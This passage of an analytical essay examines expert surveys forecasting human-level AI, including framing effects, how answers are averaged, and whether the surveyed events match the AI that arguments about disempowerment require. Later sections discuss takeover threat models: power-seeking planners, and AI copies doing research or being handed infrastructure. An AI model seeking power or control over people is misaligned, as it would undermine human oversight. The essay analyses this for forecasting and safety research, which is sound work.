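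The surveys also asked about narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a song that listeners cannot tell from a real hit. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 got earlier predicted dates and 11 got later ones, with an average shift of one year. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates could not move very far. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates by 2023, although the date for HLMI had become fourteen years earlier. Some of these delays were unavoidable, because if respondents in 2016 expected a task by 2020, anyone who thought in 2023 that AI still could not do it had to give a later date. But researchers' greater optimism about HLMI evidently did not come from seeing one task after another achieved earlier than expected.

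Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the direct forecast of 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. However, HLMI requires machines to outdo people at every task, so it has to wait for the slowest areas, and half of the projections were longer than 19 years. On the other hand, the projections leave out any acceleration, and 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, while only 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

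As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, some respondents said what they expected after HLMI. They estimated how likely machines were to become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median estimates in 2023 were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty years, compared with 10% and 50% in 2016.

### When the answers date from

Respondents to the 2023 survey answered in October of that year, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and put HLMI 24 years away. Grace and colleagues posted a preprint with the main figures in January 2024. The results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, and papers often cite them as "Grace et al., 2025". Someone who sees only the journal's date may think that researchers still put HLMI 22 years away in late 2025, after two more years of rapid progress.

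AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and was still preparing the results in October 2025. It has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The last phrase suggests that expected dates had become earlier again. If so, 2047 was already later than researchers as a group expected in 2024.

### The 2026 forecast from LEAP

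Unlike the earlier surveys, LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, and a separate group of superforecasters, some of whom qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project began in June 2025, and in the first three rounds the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out reasons for their forecasts. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, and its question about HLMI or FAOL is one of many.

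The April and May 2026 round asked about AGI, using a stricter definition than most. The system has to be on the market and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it has to outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their peers, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

The experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2039 falls to about 20%. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

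These figures are close to the 2023 HLMI forecast, which was somewhat under 80% by 2100. For 2050, the LEAP experts gave a lower probability, about 40% compared with just over 50%, even though they were answering two and a half years later, about a system that does not have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. However, LEAP's system has to be on sale, and most of the panel has to recognise it as AGI, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. Either of these requirements, or the difference between the two groups of experts, could account for the gap.

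LEAP's panel is fairly stable, so its surveys can also show whether individuals have changed their minds. Its first round, in the summer of 2025, asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. When 264 experts and superforecasters answered again nine months later, in 2026, both groups' averages had risen slightly, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

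The table sets the surveys side by side. The last column shows how far away the 50% date was when people answered.

| Survey | Replies | Event | Answer | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Computing with intelligence at adult human level | Most common answer: more than 50 years | – |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never | – |
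| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | Machine passes the Turing test | 50% by 2040 | 31 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical human | 50% by 2040 | About 27 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | 352 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2061 | 45 |
| | | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2136 | 120 |
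| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 738 | HLMI, as in 2016 | 50% by 2060 | 37 |
| | | FAOL, as in 2016 | 50% by 2164 | 142 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI, as in 2016 | 50% by 2047 | 24 |
| | | FAOL, as in 2016 | 50% by 2116 | 93 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | – | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 | 24, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Impacts surveys, which asked about the same event each time, do not fit the old complaint that AI forecasts always put human-level AI about 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom mention this complaint, and several numbers in the last column are close to 25. But between 2016 and 2023, the HLMI date in the AI Impacts surveys moved fourteen years earlier, whereas it would have moved seven years later if researchers had been repeating a fixed waiting time.

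### Recent surveys on other questions

In a survey of 475 people for a 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. This counts against Dung's argument for P1, which relies on scaling. But the result is not a forecast of when HLMI will arrive, and a researcher with this doubt could still expect HLMI by 2047 if they thought someone would find a better method in time.

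*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest survey so far, with more than 4,000 respondents. It was meant to find out whether researchers share the concerns that dominate public debate and the priorities of technology companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That preference is compatible with almost any forecast. Some researchers may want a slowdown because they expect human-level AI within a few years, and others because of the harm that much weaker systems could do.

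## How wording and averaging change the forecast date

The 2023 forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 depends on the questions AI Impacts chose and on how it combined 1,714 sets of answers. AI Impacts varied the wording between respondents, which shows how much the wording mattered, and published the anonymised answers so that others can try different calculations. Changing the wording moves the 50% date by up to seven decades. The averaging method affects that date less, but it considerably changes the later part of the forecast, which matters for a premise about AI arriving by 2100.

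### Years or probabilities

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the respondents to fixed-probabilities questions and half to fixed-years questions, and each person kept the same format throughout. The combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years, in 2057, in the fixed-years group. Because the assignment was random, the difference must come almost entirely from the format. A difference caused by how a question is worded, rather than by what it asks, is called a framing effect.

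The raw answers in Adamczewski's table already show the effect. When AI Impacts asked one group in how many years HLMI would be 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years. When it asked the other group how likely HLMI was within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. The median reached 50% only when the question asked about 40 years.

The forecasts for individual occupations show the same pattern. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. If the fixed-probabilities group had the same expectations, about half of its members should have put the 50% date after 2043, but only about 15% did.

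Fixed-years questions also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The formats plausibly differ because each gives respondents numbers to start from. Someone who reads "10 years", "20 years" and "40 years" may take this as the normal range for an answer and treat ten years as very soon. Someone asked how many years it will take until HLMI is 90% likely may be reluctant to write 300. The median answer to that question was 50 years, but the fixed-years group gave HLMI only a 50% chance within 40 years. A person who held both opinions would expect the probability to rise by 40 percentage points in one decade.

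The last year respondents were asked about was 40 years away for HLMI but 50 for occupations because of a mistake in an earlier survey. AI Impacts' researchers kept the mistake so that the results would stay comparable.

This effect is a modest problem for the premise that advanced AI will arrive by 2100, since 2040 and 2057 are both well before then. Even 2057 implies a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, which further suggests that expectations moved earlier between the two surveys.

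### Tasks or occupations

The difference between the 50% dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) is much larger. It is also odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Suppose that HLMI does entail FAOL. Then any future in which HLMI exists by 2050 is also a future in which FAOL has happened by 2050. A larger set of possibilities cannot be less probable than a smaller set inside it, so for every year *t*:

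P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

The FAOL curve should never be below the HLMI curve, so it should reach 50% in the same year or earlier. In the survey, it is far below the HLMI curve and reaches that level 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues point out that HLMI should imply FAOL, or come close to it, whether an occupation is a complex task, a collection of tasks, or something closely connected with tasks. The definition of HLMI covers "every task", which includes the things workers do to hold a job together, such as deciding what to do next or noticing that a plan has stopped working. A critic might object that a list of tasks leaves these things out, but this is more convincing as an account of what respondents had in mind. If they pictured tasks as short, separate exercises of the kind that AI researchers use as benchmarks, they were forecasting something easier than HLMI as defined.

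Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. The coherence argument applies to a single person's beliefs, so applying it to the group takes an extra step. Both fixed-years groups gave a probability for 20 years ahead, with means of 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Suppose everyone had answered both questions on separate occasions, without noticing the connection, and the averages had been the same. The average difference of about 22 percentage points could only come from people who gave FAOL the lower probability. One person's answers can differ by at most 100 points, so at least 22% of respondents would have been incoherent. If the typical contradiction were 40 points, more than half would have been.

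Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the people asked about FAOL happened to be more sceptical. The two dates were also more than sixty years apart in both earlier surveys. The gap must therefore come from the questions, which differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation".

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. People answering about FAOL could allow for a world war or some other catastrophe that stops research. Coherence then requires less of them:

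P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI by *t*, given no disruption)

With the mean answers for 20 years ahead, this becomes 12.3% ≥ P(no disruption) × 34.7%, so the probability of no disruption can be at most about 35%. If the missing assumption explained the whole difference, researchers would have to think there was roughly a 65% chance of a major disruption to science by 2043. This is only approximate, because the calculation treats the group as one person with average views. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the average one is. The missing assumption probably explains some of the difference, but not most of it.

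Before answering the FAOL question, respondents also gave dates for four particular jobs and for one that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues sort the jobs named as among the last into standard categories. The most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Respondents had therefore just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate when they gave a date for FAOL, which cannot come before the hardest job is automatable. The HLMI question does not prompt respondents to look for the hardest task.

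This may mean that the FAOL answers are better, because the respondents had considered the jobs likely to be automated last, which determine the date. But people who concentrate on obstacles can also overestimate them. AI researchers most often chose work like their own as the last job to be automated, which may be a sign of this. They may think too highly of that work, or they may know its difficulties better than those of other jobs.

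Grace and colleagues suggest two other possible causes, based on their experience of testing the questions. First, respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". That would make their FAOL forecasts later, but probably not by seventy years, given other answers in the same survey. Respondents who gave a date for installing the electrical wiring in a new house put the 50% point only 17 years away, and the forecast for folding laundry was under ten years. Second, respondents may have taken "full automation of labor" to mean that machines are doing all the work, although the question told them to consider feasibility and not adoption. The phrase sounds like a description of an economy, and a researcher who expects laws, trade unions and customers to resist automation could easily add many decades.

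The list of jobs and the confusion with adoption seem the most promising explanations, but the published results cannot distinguish between them. AI Impacts could test the effect of the list by asking some respondents about HLMI after the list and others about FAOL without it. If the list is responsible, the HLMI and FAOL dates should move closer together.

### A range of opinion, or no settled opinion

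Saying that researchers expect human-level AI between 2047 and 2116 is more honest than quoting only one of the two dates, but it assumes that researchers have an underlying forecast that one question makes too early and the other too late. The explanations above do not support that assumption. If the list of jobs corrects an oversight, the FAOL date fairly reports considered opinion and the HLMI date is too early. If respondents confused feasibility with adoption, the HLMI date is the fair report. A year in the middle, such as 2080, does not describe what researchers think in either case.

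Another reading is that most respondents have no settled forecast and form one when they see the question. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. This view has some support, since only 7.6% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The rest may have worked out an answer in a minute or two from whatever the question brought to mind.

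Still, the answers are more consistent than random guesses would be. The two framing effects went in the same direction in all three surveys, and both the HLMI and the FAOL date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Respondents seem to have a general sense of how fast AI is progressing, but they convert it into very different numbers when the question changes. If so, a change over time in the answers to one question is better evidence about opinion than any single date.

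Surveying more people would not remove a framing effect, because it pushes everyone who sees the question in the same direction. Averaging helps when people's errors are independent, since those errors tend to cancel out, which is why a crowd can outperform most of its members. Grace and colleagues accept that framing effects suggest even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

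The choice between the questions also affects which date readers see. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This quick check of a small sample suggests that a typical reader of this literature sees the earlier date and has no reason to suspect that there is a later one.

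### What LEAP's panelists thought they were answering

A different wording problem came to light in November 2025. In LEAP's first round, the organisers described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The organisers' report and their announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented these figures as the chance of each scenario.

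In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who thinks 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

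The blogger titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* uses invented numbers to show how far a forecaster's probability of rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". In the example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if it is not. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. With the same 90% and 20% figures, a forecaster who expects a share of 23% must think rapid progress is only about 4% likely.

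The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores these forecasts by squared error, which rewards people for giving the expected share, 36% in this example. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Probably few panelists worked this out, and at least one, a superforecaster, later admitted misunderstanding the question, so it is unclear what the average of 23% measures.

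By early December the organisers had corrected the wording in the report and the announcement, and had defended the question itself. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but LEAP can count the panel's votes to see who forecast them well. Asking about the whole panel also reduces the influence of a stubborn person who will call progress rapid whatever happens. These are good reasons to include such a question. titotal suggests also asking directly for the probability of each scenario, which LEAP could not score but readers could interpret. The dispute concerned only one of the report's 18 questions.

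Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours. Such an ambitious minimum might lead panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers futures with less progress than the slow scenario, and said some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Either way, people evidently read the same description of a future AI system very differently.

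The dispute has some bearing on LEAP's 2026 forecast of AGI, which is also about what panelists will later say. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for a probability, so the confusion with vote shares does not arise. But the median answer of 80% combines the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that the panel recognises it. Panelists who expect their colleagues to be slow to agree should also give a later year than the one in which they expect AGI.

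### When a format changes an answer 750,000-fold

Bouchard also cites an experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues published in 2023. They asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

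The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so it does not show which of them had the effect. It also tested members of the public rather than AI researchers. In its FAQ, AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers' answers change as easily. A person who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social impact of advanced AI, and so have probably met other examples of tiny risks, give similar or slightly higher probabilities of catastrophe. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, either. There could still be a smaller effect among researchers, and only a test on researchers could rule it out.

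Forecasts of arrival are less exposed to this problem than forecasts of catastrophe. A respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years is unlikely to mean one in a million. Low answers about FAOL are more exposed. The median respondent gave it a 2% chance within 20 years, which might mean anything from a real one-in-fifty chance to a polite no. How much such answers affect the combined forecast depends on the method of averaging.

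### From three answers to one curve

Before fitting any curves, Grace and colleagues cleaned each respondent's three pairs of year and probability. They removed sets in which the probability fell as time passed. When someone had evidently written a calendar year instead of a number of years, they converted it. They recorded "never" as 100 million years.

They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. The gamma distribution is a standard way to describe how long one might wait for an event. In its cumulative form it gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years:

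F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/θ) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*

The curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. The number *k* sets its shape, for instance whether it rises fastest at the start or after a delay, and θ stretches or compresses it in time. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. A computer fits the curve to each respondent's three points by finding the *k* and θ that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.

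A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski found that most of the fits were acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched two of the points but was far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent said that an event was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand.

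Squared error is part of the reason. It weights a difference of five percentage points the same everywhere on the scale, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski prefers log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast.

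Any smooth curve fitted to a respondent's answers is guesswork beyond the last one. Respondents who were asked the fixed-years questions about FAOL gave no probability for any date after 2073, and their median answer for that year was 10%. For most of them, the year when FAOL becomes 50% likely therefore comes entirely from extending the curve. The 2116 date for FAOL rests partly on such extensions, whereas the 2047 date for HLMI falls within the period that AI Impacts asked about.

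### Mean and median

Finally, AI Impacts combines the individual curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose three respondents have curves that reach 50% after 10, 30 and 200 years. For simplicity, assume each curve is exponential, which is the gamma curve with *k* = 1. A respondent with a median of *m* years then gives the event a probability of 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*) of happening within *t* years.

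| Years from now | Median of 10 years | Median of 30 years | Median of 200 years | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 21% | 3% | 25% |
| 31 | 88% | 51% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 29% | 73% |
| 348 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% |

The mean curve reaches 50% after about 31 years, close to the middle respondent's 30. But it takes about 348 years to reach 90%, compared with 100 for the middle respondent. After a century, two of the three respondents are at least 90% sure, but the mean is only 73% because the most sceptical respondent is still at 29%. Any further rise in the mean then depends mostly on the sceptical respondent's probability.

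If we instead take the median of the probabilities, we get the middle respondent's curve, because these three curves never cross. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the other two respondents are. If the sceptic's 50% point were 2,000 years away rather than 200, the median curve would stay the same, but the mean would take far longer to reach 90%.

The real data show much the same pattern. Adamczewski found that for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four named occupations, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. The median therefore concentrates more of the probability in fewer years, which makes the group look more confident.

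Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works badly. The mean answer to when FAOL will be 50% likely is about 784,000 years, whereas the median is 70. If "never" counts as 100 million years, eight such answers in every thousand are enough to produce a mean that large.

Statisticians often recommend another method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, it gives about 3.2%, and if the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, it gives about 1.0%. The same change lowers the ordinary mean only from 5.5% to 5.05%. But this method cannot handle answers of 0% or 100%, which many respondents gave, since a single 0% makes the group's forecast zero. If a respondent's 0% means "very unlikely", it makes sense to use the ordinary mean or the median, because one such answer does not reduce either of them to zero.

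### The reanalysis and its date of 2073

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduced Adamczewski's work and released his code, so that anyone can vary the method. His preferred analysis changes the method by using the flexible curves, taking the median instead of the mean, and pooling the answers about HLMI and FAOL, treating the two as versions of the same question. More people answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. This gives a 50% chance by 2073.

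| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The date of 2843 in the FAOL row shows the same effect as the sceptic in the example. Most of the fitted curves put the probability of FAOL close to 100% by 2500, but a significant minority are still low enough to hold the mean down. The pooled 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for HLMI alone because it uses the median, even though half of its weight comes from the much later FAOL answers.

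The choice of averaging method matters more for the premise that advanced AI will arrive by 2100 than for the 50% date. The pooled median is not far below 80% by 2100. The mean curves for the two questions are somewhat under 80% and somewhat under 50% in that year, so their simple average would be a little over 60%. Both figures come from the same answers and give the two questions equal weight.

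Adamczewski has high confidence in the flexible curves, which hardly change anything, and moderate confidence in pooling. His confidence that the median is an improvement is "very low", and he chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines years or probabilities. He defends pooling on practical grounds, arguing that most people will remember only one number and, given two, will pick the one that suits them. He adds that anyone who objects to combining different framings should also object to the published dates, which already combine fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

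That is a fair point against critics who accept 2047 and reject 2073. But equal weights are a convention, and the coherence argument gives no reason to prefer them. If only one set of answers, HLMI or FAOL, is mistaken, the best forecast would leave that set out. Averaging to get 2073 reasonably summarizes what respondents wrote, but it does not correct the framing effect.

### What "50% by 2047" means

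In the HLMI forecast, 2047 is the year by which the mean probability given by respondents reaches 50%, which does not imply that half of them expect HLMI by then. If every respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, the mean would be 50%, but nobody would think it more likely than not. The mean would also be 50% if half of them were certain that HLMI would arrive by then and the other half were certain that it would not. In the example with three respondents, the mean reaches 50% after 31 years, by which time two-thirds of the group think that the event is more likely than not to have happened.

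The share of respondents who expected HLMI by 2047 depends on the question's format. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median respondent put the 50% date 20 years away, in 2043, so at least half thought HLMI was at least as likely as not by 2047. In the fixed-years group, the median probability was 30% for 2043 and did not reach 50% until 2063, so the share was probably well under half.

The average also doesn't show how widely the answers vary. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, a quarter of respondents put the chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. On FAOL, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The mean for 2100 is just under 50%, but few respondents gave an answer close to that.

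The published graphs can make researchers seem to agree more than they do, because Grace and colleagues draw a narrow band labelled as a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. The band shows how precisely the survey measures the average, and it narrows as more people reply. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole graph. Researchers themselves may not realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their view of the timing of HLMI differed from a typical AI researcher's, 44% chose "not much" and only 10% chose "a lot".

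## Whether the surveyed event is the one the argument needs

The AI Impacts surveys collect forecasts of when machines will do every task, or every job, better and more cheaply than people. The arguments about disempowerment concern machines that could take control of humanity's future. The survey dates might be too late for the arrival premise, because AI could become able to take control long before it can do every job, or too early, because it could learn to do every job without becoming able to take control.

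### What the arguments require

Carlsmith's APS systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (advanced capabilities), and they make plans (agentic planning) with an understanding of what power would achieve (strategic awareness). A strategically aware system could predict what would happen if people tried to turn it off about as well as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans.

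Agentic planning is less demanding than it may sound. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a planner, though it models only the board and so lacks strategic awareness. A planner doesn't need long-term goals, and it can have no goals at all when nobody has given it a task. But a language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions.

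Dung uses a looser category, "powerful AI", which is superior to humans in some domains that grant significant power but need not match them at everything. He thinks many kinds of powerful AI, but not all, could disempower humanity. His arrival premise, P1, is about the kinds that would succeed if they tried.

Carlsmith deliberately set a lower threshold. He regards it as closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one, and accepts that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening even in large numbers. So his first premise could be true by 2070 while Dung's P1 was still false, and a survey might support his premise without supporting P1.

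### What each surveyed event guarantees

If HLMI guaranteed that dangerous AI would exist, the probability of dangerous AI by any year would be at least the forecast probability of HLMI by that year. The table shows to what extent each surveyed event guarantees dangerous AI.

| Surveyed event | Better than the best humans at tasks that bring power? | Planning and strategic awareness? | Able to overpower humanity? |
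|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | Yes, on the natural reading | Very probably | Not by definition |
| FAOL | Yes, on the natural reading | Very probably | Not by definition |
| HLMI, 2012–13 survey | No | Not by definition | Not by definition |
| LEAP's AGI | Not quite | Probably | Not by definition |

If "better than human workers" means better than the best of them, machines that do every task better than human workers have advanced capabilities, because those tasks include research and hacking. Although the definition of HLMI does not mention planning, "every task" includes running a company or a laboratory for years, and it is hard to see how machines could do that better than people without making and carrying out plans. They would also have to understand what money, computing power and people's cooperation make possible, which is most of what strategic awareness requires.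 HLMI might consist of thousands of specialised machines, but these could still count as one system, because Carlsmith allows a system to have many interacting parts. HLMI therefore comes close to guaranteeing an APS system, but it does not guarantee one that would win a struggle with humanity, which P1 requires.

Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI guarantees much less. A machine could carry out most professions as well as a typical human and still do science poorly or not at all.

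LEAP's AGI has to outperform very good professionals at most of their non-physical tasks, but it could still be worse than the best scientists, and the tasks it cannot do might be the ones that matter most for power. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a higher threshold, outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is closer to Carlsmith's condition. Even under the lower standard, a single system with very good skills in every profession might be more dangerous than any human specialist.

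### Why the HLMI date may be too late

HLMI arrives only when machines have mastered every task, but AI could be dangerous once it has mastered a few particular ones. If nursing and plumbing are the last tasks to be mastered, a system could surpass every human at research and hacking years before HLMI arrives.

Dung gives reasons why superiority in a few domains might be enough. Computers pass signals much faster than neurons do, and they don't get tired. Training a leading system also takes far more computing power than running it, so developers who have trained one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. The copies might do AI research and produce more capable successors. People might also give them control of important infrastructure for the sake of efficiency.

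The 2023 survey offers some support for this argument. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 narrow tasks, and the aggregate forecast reached 50% within ten years for 33 of them. One of the 33 was finding and patching a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, which takes much the same skill as hacking. Respondents thus expected at least one ability relevant to power to arrive about fourteen or more years before HLMI.

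The respondents did not, however, expect manual work to delay HLMI. They expected machines to be able to install the wiring in a house before they could write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference. They expected proving publishable theorems to come later still, and full automation of the job of AI researcher to come after HLMI. If research were one of the last abilities to arrive, AI that was dangerous because of its research would not arrive much earlier than HLMI. But these were expectations in October 2023, and the premise depends on the order in which AI actually acquires the abilities. The longer AI can do research before it can do manual work, the more the HLMI date overstates the wait for dangerous AI.

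### Why it may be too early

A machine can do a task without having goals of its own. Carlsmith gives several reasons an automated economy might make little use of strategically aware planners: translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require planning, specialised machines are often more efficient, and developers may avoid building planners because they are risky.

These are reasons to doubt that people will build such systems, so they matter for his second premise, about incentives. The arrival premise requires only that people could build them, and a society with machines for every task would probably know how to build a planner even if it preferred not to.

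The lack of goals weakens P1 even less. In Dung's example, Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating him at chess even though Carlsen might choose to lose. An AI can likewise be capable of disempowering humanity without ever trying to. P4 addresses whether it would try.

P1 faces a more serious problem if machines that do every job would still lose to humanity. Machines could be better than each worker at that worker's job without being stronger than humanity, which acts in large groups and would have powerful machines of its own. Carlsmith expects any APS systems to exist alongside a wide variety of other AI systems, some of which may help people manage the risk. He also concedes that the familiar comparison between our power over chimpanzees and AI's power over us may hold only if AI automates more of human thinking than his threshold requires.

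A reader who finds this convincing may think that only machines vastly better than people would be dangerous. The 2023 answers are still of some use to that reader. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within thirty years. Multiplying the two gives at least 30% by 2077:

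P(vastly better machines by 2077) ≥ 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

This figure is a minimum because such machines might also exist by 2077 if HLMI came after 2047. It is rough because it combines a mean with a median from different respondents and assumes that the 60% applies to an early HLMI. AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so machines no smarter than people would count if they cost a thousandth as much.

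### What researchers expect of AI in 2043

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a list of eleven traits and asked, for each one, how likely it was that any of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have it. Between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait. The median answer was below "even chance" (40% to 60%) for only one trait, "take actions to attain power".

The result seems to favour those who separate skill from power. In the preprint by Grace and colleagues, 81.4% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. The low figure for power-seeking is more striking because a single leading system that sought power would have been enough to make the statement true.

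However, respondents were judging what systems will do, not what they will be able to do, so the result is evidence about P4 and Carlsmith's later premises more than about arrival. The answers also depend on the deadline. A respondent might give HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 75% chance of seeking power if it arrives, and think that nothing weaker would seek power. That respondent should put the chance of power-seeking by 2043 at 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%, which is below "even chance", although they think HLMI would probably seek power once it existed.

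Another of the eleven traits is closer to agentic planning. In the preprint, 82.3% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals". A program that wins a computer game by exploiting a bug might fit that description, so the trait falls well short of strategic awareness. But the result suggests that most respondents did not picture the AI of 2043 as a set of passive tools.

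### Two imagined systems

Suppose one laboratory builds a system, "the researcher", that surpasses every human at scientific research and hacking but cannot do any manual work. Another laboratory builds a system, "the servant", that does every job, including manual ones, better and more cheaply than people, but acts only when instructed.

| Does it count as… | The researcher | The servant |
|---|---|---|
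| HLMI or FAOL in the AI Impacts surveys? | No | Yes |
| LEAP's AGI? | No, unless it also excels at all other office work | Yes, once it is on sale and the panel agrees |
| Carlsmith's APS system? | Yes, if it plans with strategic awareness | Probably, while it carries out an instruction |
| Dung's powerful AI? | Yes | Yes |
| AI capable of disempowering humanity? | Perhaps | Perhaps |

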